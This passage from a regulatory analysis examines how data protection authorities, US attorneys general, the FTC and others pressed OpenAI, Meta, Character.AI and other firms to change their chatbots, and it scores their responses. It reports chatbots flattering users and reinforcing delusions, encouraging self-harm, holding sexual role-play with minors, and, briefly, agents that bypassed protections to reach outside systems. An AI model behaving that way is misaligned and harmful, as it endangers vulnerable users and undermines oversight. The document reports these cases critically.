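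The first measure in the top two rows is the paywall, which by itself barely counts as a narrow fix. The filter that followed belongs at the third level. It might have reached the fourth if the notices had covered only Grok's public replies on X, though the leotards would still count against it. But India's letter named xAI's other services, and Ofcom had written to xAI as well as to X. The app and website kept producing the images, and Reuters could still obtain them two weeks after the announcement. This level is based on tests from January 2026, and a later, unannounced improvement would raise it.

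Ofcom's complaint about the age gates got the best response of the three. It described a specific fault that X could reproduce and repair, and X made the repair without giving up a popular feature.

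## Data protection regulators make demands of chatbot developers

Data protection authorities can investigate how a company built its model, whereas Ofcom could question X about pictures posted on X but had little power over the model that made them. Anyone who trains a chatbot on text from the web collects personal data, including people's names, addresses, opinions and illnesses. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK's version of it, the company needs a legal ground for using that data. It must also tell people what it is doing with their data and let them see, correct or erase what it holds about them. Italy's authority enforced these duties against OpenAI with a binding order. The UK's authority, the ICO, instead supervised a group of developers and then announced what they had agreed to.

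### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed payment details of some subscribers. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy. Besides the bug, the Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people what it did with their data, and it saw no legal basis for collecting personal data in bulk to train a model. It also objected that ChatGPT's statements about people were sometimes false, and that OpenAI did not check users' ages although its terms excluded children under 13. OpenAI had 20 days to report what it had done in response, and risked a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover.

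OpenAI could not run a chatbot for Italians without processing their data, so on 31 March it closed ChatGPT to users in Italy. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company deferred to the Italian government but thought it was following all privacy laws. Company executives met the Garante by video link on 5 April, and on 11 April the authority set its conditions for lifting the order. Most were due by 30 April. OpenAI had to:

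- publish a notice explaining how ChatGPT uses personal data, and show it to Italian users before they signed up;
- stop citing its contract with users as the legal ground for training, and rely either on consent or on "legitimate interest", which allows use without consent if the company's reasons outweigh the effect on the people concerned;
- give everyone, including people who had never used ChatGPT, a way to object to the use of their data;
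- let people have false statements about them corrected, or erased if correction was technically impossible;
- ask users their age at once, and propose a real age check by 31 May;
- run a publicity campaign in the Italian media.

ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April. OpenAI had published the notice, added an objection form that anyone in Europe could use, and begun asking for a date of birth. It told the Garante that correcting false statements was technically impossible for the time being, and offered erasure instead. The Garante welcomed the changes and said it still expected the age check and the publicity campaign.

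In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million for training its models without an adequate legal basis, being insufficiently transparent, lacking age checks and failing to notify it of the March 2023 breach. It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign. OpenAI appealed, saying the fine was disproportionate and nearly twenty times its Italian revenue for the period. The Court of Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later.

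The annulment weakens the Garante's position in future cases, since companies can now cite a court ruling that overturned the regulator's largest decision on a chatbot. But OpenAI had made its changes twenty months before the Garante announced the fine. The possibility of a fine existed from the start and may have helped persuade OpenAI, though losing a national market while other European authorities watched was probably the stronger pressure.

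### DeepSeek's two-day exchange

The Garante started with questions in the case of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose chatbot suddenly became popular in January 2025. On 28 January it asked the two companies behind the service what personal data they collected, from where, for what purposes and on what legal basis, and whether they stored it in China. It also asked how they had trained the model and what they told people whose data they had scraped from the web. It gave them 20 days to reply.

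The next day the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante found the reply wholly inadequate. On 30 January it ordered the companies to stop processing Italian users' data and opened an investigation.

An order works best on a company that wants to return to the market. OpenAI negotiated because it had paying subscribers in Italy and plans for the rest of Europe. DeepSeek gave up its place in the app stores and denied that the Garante had any power over it. The Garante had few means of compelling a company with no office in the EU.

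### The ICO's review of ten developers

The ICO also began in April 2023, when it published questions for developers to ask themselves, according to its *Response to the consultation series on generative AI* (2024). A five-part consultation followed in January 2024 and drew more than 200 responses. That December, the ICO's *Generative AI developers, it's time to tell people* (2024) criticised "a serious lack of transparency", especially about training data, and called on developers to explain how they were using people's information. OpenAI had been publishing a notice of that kind since its return to Italy twenty months earlier. The ICO evidently did not think the industry had followed OpenAI's example, or that the notices were good enough.

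In 2025 the ICO set up a programme to supervise developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that chatbots and other products run on. Stan (2026) reports in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* that the ICO chose eleven companies based on their risk of breaking the rules, their share of the UK market and their use of higher-risk training data. It paused its work with one of them, xAI, when it opened its formal investigation of Grok. On 8 October 2026 it announced that the other ten had "made, or committed to make" changes. The ten were Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI.

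The programme began in 2025, so it had run for at most 21 months when Stan described it as two years of scrutiny. Counting from the public demand of December 2024 gives 22 months.

According to *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026), the ICO told developers to identify a lawful basis for using personal data in training, be meaningfully transparent about that use, enable people to exercise their rights, and show that their safeguards materially reduce risk. The Garante made similar demands in 2023, but also required age checks. DeepSeek's presence on the list is striking, given its answer to the Garante. It may have found talks easier to accept than an order, or it may have wanted the British market more by then.

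"Made, or committed to make" covers both completed changes and promised ones, and the published examples include one of each. Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* reports that Anthropic has updated its privacy policy for non-users to explain the separate purposes for which it processes personal data at each stage of developing a model. Apple has said it will update its privacy documents and its legitimate interests assessment, in which a company weighs its reasons for using data against the rights of the people concerned. The additions will cover the purposes of processing training data, Apple's safety measures and the filters it uses to exclude some material. DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026) lists the changes for the companies as a group, which are clearer information, stronger ways for people to exercise their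 rights and tougher assessments of safeguards.

The ICO says it is monitoring progress against the commitments and will intervene where organisations expose people to avoidable harm or go ahead without adequate safeguards. Anyone can compare Anthropic's policy with an older copy, but a legitimate interests assessment is usually an internal document, so the public will have to rely on the ICO to report whether Apple has improved its assessment. The statutory code of practice on AI that the ICO is preparing may set a firmer standard. Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) predicts that the finished code will become the ICO's benchmark for good practice.

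Supervision can change how companies process data as well as what they document. The ICO's *We're influencing change to AI products and services* (2026) reports that the regulator's earlier engagement with Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta improved transparency and security, and stopped some data processing until the companies could meet their legal obligations. LinkedIn suspended training on its UK members' data in 2024 after the ICO raised concerns. RPC's *ICO Statement on Generative AI Model Training* said LinkedIn would probably resume after further talks, possibly in an altered form. The ICO secured the pause without an order, in a case where it could identify the data and LinkedIn could simply stop using it.

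### Cheap demands and hard ones

Most of what the companies did for either regulator did not change their models. A privacy notice takes lawyers some weeks to write. Anthropic's *Model training notice* lists public web pages, datasets from third parties, some users' conversations and data the company generates itself, and states that some of this will incidentally include personal information. An opt-out for users' conversations is also easy to offer, because the developer can mark an account and leave its chats out of the next training run. A date-of-birth box, which stops almost no one, takes almost no work to add.

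Objections from people who have never used the product are harder to honour. The developer has to find one person in a vast amount of scraped text, where many people share a name and some pages give no name. Data protection law relaxes some rights when an organisation cannot identify the people in its data. SCL's *ICO responses to consultation series on generative AI* notes that a developer relying on this rule must demonstrate that it cannot identify them, and must let people supply more information that would help identify them. Even a successful objection mostly affects the next model, because the current one has already been trained.

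Correction and erasure inside a trained model are harder still. A bank can correct a customer's date of birth by editing one record, but a language model has no such record. Training adjusts billions of numbers slightly for each passage of text, and each number contributes to answers on many unrelated subjects. Researchers can edit some individual facts, but an edited model may still give the old answer when someone rephrases the question. No developer will retrain a model for one complaint, so companies often offer an output filter as erasure. According to Simmons & Simmons' *ICO Consultation on Generative AI and Data Protection*, developers told the ICO that honouring individual rights was difficult, while creative industries said that AI development often disregards those rights.

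How much this matters in law depends on whether the model itself contains personal data. If it does, the right to erasure applies to the model as well as to the training files. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that a language model stores no personal data, because it holds only fragments of words and the statistical relations between them. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, said later that year that each model needs its own assessment. The ICO has now published its position too. It warns, Poireault reports, that people can increasingly extract training data from models, including email signatures and passwords. This is a serious difficulty for the Hamburg argument, because it is hard to maintain that a model doesn't contain a password that someone can get out of it.

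"Special category" data, such as information about health, religion or sexual orientation, poses a further problem because the law prohibits companies from using it except under narrow conditions. Jameson points out in *Mind the gap* that none of those conditions fits model training neatly, yet a company that scrapes the web broadly is likely to collect some of this data. Filters help, but the company often cannot know what it has collected until afterwards. The EDPB suggests in draft guidelines that incidental collection may escape the prohibition if the processing resembles a search engine's, the collection is unintentional, the company could not easily have known in advance, and it takes measures against spreading the data. The comparison with search engines seems strained, because a model developer cannot remove data in minutes, as a search engine can by delisting a page.

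The ICO acknowledges that current training practices present "technical challenges" for compliance with UK law, and it has raised the matter with the government. So a developer could keep every promise it made in the review and still not comply with the law. The government might respond by pressing for better technology or by relaxing the rules. When the Garante faced the same difficulty in April 2023, it accepted erasure where correction was impossible.

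### Four regulators write about personal agents

The ICO's next concern is AI agents. *The Future of Agentic AI*, by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), defines them as systems that assess goals, plan and act on a user's behalf. Four UK regulators coordinate their work through the DRCF: the ICO, Ofcom, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Competition and Markets Authority. One product can concern all four. Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026) repeats the forum's example of a shopping assistant, which handles personal data and payments and may also raise questions of online safety and fair competition.

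By October 2026 the ICO had made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments. In some reported cases, agents had bypassed protections and got into outside systems. In November the four regulators wrote in a joint letter that some makers of personal AI agents had not engaged with them early or openly.

That complaint shows that a supervised review is weak because it depends on companies taking part. The ICO could wait 21 months for ten developers partly because they were talking to it, and partly because a privacy notice can be rewritten at any time. But an agent with access to someone's email and bank account can do damage in its first week. If the agent's developer won't take part, the ICO can still use its legal powers to demand information and order changes, which makes its method much more like the Garante's.

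### The record on the common measure

| Notice | First reply | First measure | Confirmed remedy | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garante to OpenAI, 30 March 2023 | 1 day | 1 day | 29 days for notices and forms; blank for accuracy | 3, narrow fix |
| Garante to DeepSeek, 28 January 2025 | within 2 days | 1 day, if DeepSeek withdrew the app itself | blank | 2, acknowledgement |
| ICO to Anthropic, date unpublished | unknown | by October 2026 | blank | 3, narrow fix |
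| ICO to Apple, date unpublished | unknown | blank | blank | 2, acknowledgement |

OpenAI's score is for the service that returned to Italy. OpenAI would score higher on its notices and forms alone, but the Garante had also complained of false statements, which OpenAI could only offer to remove one at a time. The Garante had asked for information from DeepSeek and received none, so DeepSeek's missing app does not count as a partial withdrawal. Apple will rise from its current level to the third once it makes the changes it has promised. The other eight companies in the ICO's review could be at either level, and the regulators' letter on agents is too recent to score.

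## State attorneys general write to chatbot companies about children

An American state attorney general, the state's chief law officer, can demand documents from a chatbot company by subpoena, but to force a change has to sue and persuade a judge, usually under a consumer protection law against unfair or deceptive business practices. The Garante, by contrast, could order OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data on the day it wrote. Attorneys general write to companies to warn them that a suit may follow. In 2025 large groups of attorneys general sent AI companies several such warnings about children, and within fourteen months some of the signatories had sued.

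### Two letters to the industry

On 25 August 2025, attorneys general of 44 jurisdictions (2025) wrote to the chief executives of eight general AI and technology companies (OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Apple, Anthropic, xAI and Perplexity AI) and five businesses known for companion or character chatbots (Character Technologies, Replika, Luka, Nomi AI and Chai AI). Luka makes Replika, so the thirteen addressees are probably twelve companies. Reuters had reported eleven days earlier that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to flirt with children. The attorneys general wrote that this appeared to break their criminal laws and cited two lawsuits over chatbots and teenagers.

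The attorneys general set no deadline, listed no safeguards and did not request a reply. They told the companies, "Don't hurt kids," and warned, "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it." The word "knowingly" gives the letter some legal use, because a company that has received it will find it harder to plead ignorance.

On 9 December state attorneys general (2025) sent the same thirteen addressees a second, far more detailed letter about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". Sycophancy is a model's tendency to produce answers that please the user, for example by flattering people or agreeing with their fears. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards a model for answers people rate highly, and the attorneys general blamed sycophancy partly on this method because people often prefer agreement to accuracy. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads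 Coalition of 42 Attorneys General*, Pennsylvania, New Jersey, West Virginia and Massachusetts led the group. California, which had signed in August, did not sign this letter.

The attorneys general argued that the companies might be breaking laws on product defects, risk warnings, deceptive practices and children's online privacy. They added that encouraging someone to commit a crime is itself a crime in many states, and that giving mental health advice without a licence is illegal. They then made sixteen requests, which asked each company to:

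- write policies on sycophantic and delusional outputs and on manipulative design, and train the people who rate the model's answers;
- test models before release, publish the results, and recall a product if it cannot stop the dangerous outputs;
- keep a warning permanently on the screen where users type;
- separate revenue decisions from safety decisions, name the executives responsible for safety, and tie performance reviews to it;
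- admit outside auditors, share child-safety assessments with regulators, and let independent researchers test models before release and publish without the company's approval;
- log incidents publicly, set response times (the letter suggests 24 hours for high-risk outputs), publish complaint statistics, and tell users who were exposed to harmful outputs;
- report on its datasets and on where its models may show bias, sycophancy or delusions;
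- give users, staff and contractors working channels for complaints, with an anonymous option for users;
- stop outputs to children's accounts that encourage grooming, drug use, violence, self-harm or secrecy from parents, and fit conversations to the user's age;
- publish a protocol on when it will alert parents, police or mental health professionals.

The companies had until 16 January 2026, 38 days later, to confirm that they would make these changes and to offer dates for a meeting.

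Some of the requests are easy to check, such as the one for a warning, which anyone can look for by opening a chatbot. Other requests are close to impossible to meet. The attorneys general defined a delusional output as one that is "either false or likely to mislead the user", which would include a wrong date for a battle, and no developer can promise a model that never makes a mistake.

The evidence about children also covered fewer companies than received the letter. All ten example conversations appear to come from Character.AI, the chatbot service of Character Technologies, and most come from tests by one campaign group, ParentsTogether Action, in which adults used accounts registered to children. In one conversation, a chatbot told a user registered as a child to stop taking prescribed medication and explained how to hide this from parents. Character.AI had closed its open-ended chat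 to minors two weeks before the attorneys general wrote. The other companies could fairly reply that these were another company's failures, although the deaths listed elsewhere in the letter involved several chatbots, including ChatGPT and Meta's.

### Few public answers

The August letter did not call for a reply, and none of the companies appears to have published a reply to the December letter. In that letter, the attorneys general demanded public incident logs but asked for replies by email to four of their own staff, so the companies could respond without the public learning what they had promised.

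OpenAI did respond publicly to a narrower letter, which Rob Bonta of California and Kathleen Jennings of Delaware sent on 5 September 2025 after reports of users' deaths. As quoted in Value the Markets' *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*, they said safe deployment "will be required and enforced by our respective offices". OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, answered that the company was committed to addressing their concerns. Bonta and Jennings had leverage that the other attorneys general lacked, because OpenAI needed them not to oppose its plan to restructure as a more conventional company. They allowed the plan in October after obtaining safety commitments.

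### Meta: from a leaked rulebook to a pause for teenagers

Meta had received an earlier warning. In April 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta's chatbots, some using celebrities' voices, would hold sexual conversations with users who said they were minors. Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal demanded accountability that month (Mobley, 2025, *If You Harm Kids, You Will Answer, Attorneys General Say*). In May, 28 attorneys general asked Meta whether it had deliberately removed safeguards against sexual role-play with minors, whether this role-play was still available, and whether Meta planned to stop it. They asked for answers by 10 June (Tennessee Attorney General, 2025, *TN Attorney General Skrmetti Joins Coalition Urging Meta to Protect Kids*). If Meta answered, its reply has not been made public.

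On 14 August Reuters published extracts from Meta's internal standards for chatbots, which permitted romantic role-play with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages, which it called erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, after Reuters asked about them earlier that month. That is hard to accept as a full explanation, since Reuters reported that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the standards.

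The next day, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation and gave Meta until 19 September to produce documents. PPC Land's *US attorneys general target AI companies for child safety failures* describes a demand from Brazil, made the same day, with a 72-hour deadline. The 44 attorneys general wrote ten days later. On 29 August Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide, eating disorders or romance with teenagers, and would limit teenagers to a selection of characters meant for learning and creativity. A spokesperson described the changes as part of continuing work to strengthen protections as the company learned how young people use the tools.

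Larger changes took longer. In October Meta announced controls that would let parents switch off one-to-one chats with AI characters. In January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to the characters until a new version was ready, but let them keep using its general assistant. Meta said it did this because it was building the new version with parental controls. The suspension also came shortly before New Mexico's lawsuit over child safety on Meta's platforms went to trial.

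### Character.AI: from a mother's lawsuit to the end of open-ended chat

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, many of them made by other users. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She alleged that its chatbots had drawn him into an emotional and sexual relationship and encouraged his suicidal thoughts. The company expressed sorrow but contested the claims, arguing among other things that the chatbot's output was protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed.

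On the day Garcia sued, Character.AI announced changes for minors and a notice to users who had been chatting for an hour. Two Texas families sued that December, alleging that a chatbot had told a 17-year-old that killing his parents was an understandable response to limits on his screen time. Three days later the Texas attorney general opened an investigation, and Character.AI described a separate model for teenagers and promised parental controls. In March 2025 it began offering parents a weekly email showing how long their child had spent on the service and which characters the child had talked to, but not the content of the chats.

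These measures did not change the main activity, a private conversation of unlimited length with a character designed to hold the user's interest. In 2025, after the company introduced its model for teenagers, ParentsTogether Action's testers reported 669 harmful interactions in 50 hours. More families sued in September.

On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. It capped their use at two hours a day in the meantime, began checking ages more thoroughly, and offered tools for making stories and videos instead. The company attributed the decision to news reports, questions from regulators, and feedback from safety experts and parents. It also acknowledged concern about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers even when its content filters worked perfectly.

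In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with several families. Kentucky sued Character.AI the same month. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court document in which the company cites its costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Character.AI hoped to sell itself by early December and said in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would close the platform if no suitable buyer appeared.

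The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes a filing in which 40 attorneys general told the court that Character.AI's restrictions for minors were voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them. They asked for protections in any sale, including for the private conversations the company holds. A court order or settlement with the states could have bound a buyer more securely than restrictions announced in a blog post.

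### The FTC's compulsory questions

The FTC used a stronger instrument in September 2025, when it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to report how they tested companion chatbots, limited harm to children and warned parents. *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* (Lennett, 2025) explains that such orders support a broad study and need not lead to an enforcement case. The companies were still legally required to answer. PPC Land's *FTC orders seven AI chatbot companies to detail child safety measures* reports that they had 45 days from service to do so.

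The FTC does not appear to have published findings from the study as of early December 2026. Its previous similar study, of social media companies, took almost four years. The orders may still have had an effect, because executives who are legally required to describe their safeguards to an agency have a good reason to improve them first. The answers were due around 26 October, three days before Character.AI's announcement, and the company named regulators' questions among its reasons.

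### From letters to lawsuits

The December letter made requests, but six months later the states issued a legal demand. New York served OpenAI with a subpoena on 12 June 2026 on behalf of 42 states, according to Today.Az's *OpenAI investigated by 42 US State attorneys general* (2026). eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* identifies them as the coalition that sent the letter. Like the letter, the subpoena covered sycophancy and minors, and it added advertising, health data and how OpenAI keeps users engaged, according to the *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by Goddard (2026) in *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General*. OpenAI said it took the concerns seriously and would "engage constructively" with the attorneys general.

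On 14 October, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI, which Florida had already sued that month. The eight states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust and misled consumers about its safety, while the chatbot reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged some users to harm themselves or others. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want penalties, damages and court-ordered changes to the product. OpenAI replied that its protections for young users exceed those of many rivals and that "no system can be perfect", as quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with tighter safeguards and parental controls.

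Eight of the nine states, all but Kansas, had signed at least one of the two industry letters, so the threat was real. But most signatories had not sued OpenAI by then. Signing a joint letter takes an attorney general very little work, while a lawsuit against a company of OpenAI's size can occupy an office for years, so a company that received a letter with 44 signatures could reasonably have expected far fewer lawsuits.

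### What pushed the companies

Press reporting has the best-documented effect. Meta says it deleted the passages on children because Reuters asked about them, before the senators or the 44 attorneys general had written. The May letter had raised the same behaviour, but it produced no visible result for more than two months. Reuters had the document, so Meta could not answer in generalities.

For Character.AI, lawsuits came first and probably mattered most. The company announced new safeguards on the day of the first suit and within days of the second. The suits also prompted other pressure, since Illinois and other states began investigating the company after Garcia sued. By October 2025, though, private claims, state investigations and the FTC's questions were all putting similar pressure on the company, and it did not say in its explanation which mattered most.

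New legislation explains less of Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chat for minors than the timing suggests. California's law on companion chatbots, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 13 October 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for suicidal users, remind minors to take breaks and keep sexually explicit material from them. It does not require companies to end open-ended chat. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill the same day. Two senators introduced a federal bill to ban AI companions for minors on 28 October, one day before Character.AI's announcement. The company may have known that the bill was coming, but it probably could not have planned replacement products in one day.

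Few of the companies' changes clearly resulted from the industry letters. Meta's August changes came four days after the first letter, so the company had probably begun work on them earlier, after the Reuters report. OpenAI began estimating users' ages in January 2026, days after the December letter's deadline, but it had announced the plan in September. The best-documented changes were at Meta, Character.AI and OpenAI, which also faced lawsuits or damaging press reports. The letters may have mattered more to the states, which used them to agree on a common complaint before turning to subpoenas and courts.

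### The record on the common measure

| Notice | First reply | First measure | Confirmed remedy | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 attorneys general to Meta, 28 May 2025 | unknown | within 78 days | blank | 4, general fix |
| 44 attorneys general to Meta, 25 August 2025 | none requested | 4 days | blank | 4, general fix |
| 44 attorneys general to Character.AI, 25 August 2025 | none requested | 65 days | blank | 4, general fix |
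| 42 attorneys general to OpenAI, 9 December 2025 | unknown | 42 days | blank | 3, narrow fix |

The times show what followed each letter, whether or not the letter caused it. Meta reaches the fourth level only because it suspended teenagers' access to the characters in January 2026, and it would lose that level if it restored access. Character.AI would drop to the third if tests confirmed the states' complaint that its restrictions are incomplete. OpenAI's age estimates and settings for teenagers cover a small part of the sixteen requests, and the states allege that the harmful conversations continue. The table has no row for the FTC's orders because they requested information rather than a fix.

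## Warnings about dangerous ChatGPT users

The attorneys general complained about how chatbots treat children in general. People who warn a company about one dangerous user ask for less, usually that it close an account or call the police. The company also already has much of the evidence, because it stores the user's conversations. OpenAI received two such warnings in 2025, one from a wowho reported her stalker and one from its own software, which flagged the account of a teenager who later killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

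### Doe v. OpenAI: an account closed and restored

The woman sued in San Francisco in April 2026 under the name Jane Doe. Most of the public detail comes from the *Complaint* (2026) by her law firm, Edelson PC, and consists of allegations. Doe had not seen the man's conversations with ChatGPT when she sued. She relied on documents he had sent her, emails to OpenAI that he had copied her on, and what she saw of his behaviour.

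The man is her former boyfriend, a 53-year-old entrepreneur. After months of heavy use of GPT-4o, which OpenAI retired in February 2026, he believed he had found a cure for sleep apnea and that powerful people were watching him. Doe alleges that ChatGPT encouraged both beliefs. She also alleges that it wrote dozens of imitation psychological reports on her, with numerical scores, which he sent to her family, friends and clients.

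On 28 August 2025 OpenAI closed the user's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. He appealed at once. The company replied the same day that it had carefully reviewed the account, was upholding its decision and would consider no further appeals. On 29 August it restored his access and apologised, saying it had closed the account incorrectly.

Doe's lawyers blame a human reviewer, who they say restored an account containing conversations titled "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation". Nathan Mubasher, a lawyer quoted by the Daily Journal, called this a decision made "with full information" and harder to defend than anything the AI did. But the evidence for those titles is a screenshot that the man sent Doe on about 25 September, four weeks after the review, which does not show that either conversation existed in August. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders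 OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026), the law professor Eugene Volokh guesses that the second title refers to the man's theory that sleep apnea in mothers suffocates babies in the womb. A list of files that the man sent to OpenAI supports that guess, since one title mentions 400 million such suffocations a night. Writing of this kind might have triggered the weapons flag by mistake. If so, the reviewer was right about weapons but may never have looked for harassment.

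At the end of August the man emailed OpenAI's Trust and Safety team to demand the return of his paid subscription, and included a link to one of the reports, which gave Doe's full name. The team replied on 31 August with advice on logging in to the correct account. He answered that it was a matter of life or death and that he was writing 215 scientific papers too fast to read them.

### The notice of 13 November

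On 13 November the man emailed OpenAI's Trust and Safety and customer support addresses, alleging a century of fraud in medical literature. He blind-copied Doe, who forwarded his email to both addresses later that day with her own notice.

She gave his name and email address and called him her "ex-boyfriend and stalker". She wrote that he had used ChatGPT against her for seven months. She described a report that scored her 31.2 out of 120, and said who he had sent it to. She said ChatGPT let him produce far more material than he could have written alone, and that its authoritative style confirmed his delusions and made him less predictable. She asked OpenAI to ban him permanently and offered to supply documents. The notice did not mention a threat of violence, and the explicit threats she describes came later.

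Customer support replied the next day in an email signed with only a first name. It called her report "extremely serious and troubling" and said OpenAI was reviewing the information. Doe alleges that she heard nothing more and that the account stayed open.

A reviewer could have checked most of her notice against OpenAI's own records. The email address would have led to the account and the record of its closure, appeal and restoration in August. A search of the Trust and Safety mailbox would have turned up the man's own link to a report on Doe, which gave her a final score of 26%, equal to 31.2 out of 120. A search of his conversations for her name would presumably have found the rest. OpenAI's usage policies already prohibited harassment and scoring people on their personal traits, so the reviewer would not have had to decide whether he was dangerous. OpenAI could not have confirmed from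 its records that the two had been a couple or that he had sent the reports to her parents, but the reviewer did not need either fact to find a breach of the policies.

The man's behaviour got worse. Doe alleges that he left a voicemail on 31 December threatening her legs, and the same day had ChatGPT encode a message about her disappearance, which he sent to her and her family. On 6 January he texted to ask who was going to kill her. Police arrested him later that month, and prosecutors charged him with four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him unfit to stand trial and committed him to a mental health facility, but on 8 April it ordered his release because the state had taken too long to move him there.

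The complaint does not mention a second message from Doe to OpenAI during those months. News of the threats might have changed the company's mind, but people have little reason to report again when their first report had no effect.

### OpenAI's response and the court's order

On the day of the release order, Doe's lawyers wrote to OpenAI's lawyers asking the company to close the man's account permanently, tell Doe if he tried to come back, warn the police and any other targets, and hand over his conversations. According to Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe’s Ex Parte Application* (2026), the account was still open at that point, and on 9 April OpenAI agreed only to suspend it and take some steps against new accounts.

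OpenAI says it suspended the account a day earlier, on 8 April, when it was first informed of the situation, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). That is difficult to reconcile with customer support's reply to Doe in November, 145 days before. One possible explanation is that support never passed her notice to anyone who could act on it, so the people who suspended the account in April hadn't heard of the situation before.

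In a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI said it was reviewing the lawsuit and had suspended the relevant accounts. It added that it had worked with clinicians to improve how ChatGPT responds to distress. OpenAI did not explain in the statement what had happened to Doe's notice.

On 13 April Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account suspended until a hearing on 6 May and to give Doe's lawyers the chat logs by 17 April. OpenAI had argued that barring a person from ChatGPT for every purpose might violate the right to free speech. It cited *Packingham v. North Carolina*, in which the Supreme Court in 2017 struck down a state law that kept registered sex offenders off social media. Volokh shares the concern, particularly because the man was not a party to the case and had no chance to object. He also points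 out that the constitutional problem would not arise if OpenAI closed the account voluntarily. The result of the May hearing does not appear to be public.

### Tumbler Ridge: a warning from inside the company

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old shot her mother and brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

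O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described that decision in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, Evan Solomon. In June 2025 an automated system detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They closed the account but did not refer it to the police because they saw no "credible and imminent planning", OpenAI's threshold for referral. According to The Star's *OpenAI outlines steps to boost safety measures* (2026), the system looks for people using the models to further violent activities, but OpenAI gave no details of what the system had found.

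OpenAI has a system meant to catch banned users who return, but it found her second account only after her name became public. It then passed the account to the police.

British Columbia alleges in its lawsuit that members of the safety team recommended contacting the police and that OpenAI's leaders, including Sam Altman, overruled them. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) attributes this claim to whistleblowers who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*. O'Leary's letter presents the decision as the company's and does not mention any disagreement. If the whistleblowers are right, the software and the reviewers both identified the danger, but OpenAI's leaders decided against contacting the police.

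### What OpenAI promised Canada

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's safety staff and met them on 24 February. Solomon wanted AI companies to pass on credible signs of violence promptly, and he told reporters that OpenAI had brought no substantial new safety measures to the meeting, according to Bloomberg Law's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026). O'Leary's letter followed two days later, with four commitments:

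- to keep strengthening the criteria for telling the police, with advice from the government and experts, and to be open about its referrals;
- to set up direct contacts with Canadian police;
- to direct users in distress to help in their own country or region;
- to get better at detecting banned users who return, and to review from time to time how sensitive its automated systems are.

O'Leary also disclosed in the letter that OpenAI had changed its threshold for referring accounts "several months ago". Reviewers no longer needed to see a target, a method and a time in the conversation if other signs suggested imminent violence. Experts in mental health and behaviour now helped with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, O'Leary wrote, OpenAI would have referred the account it closed in June.

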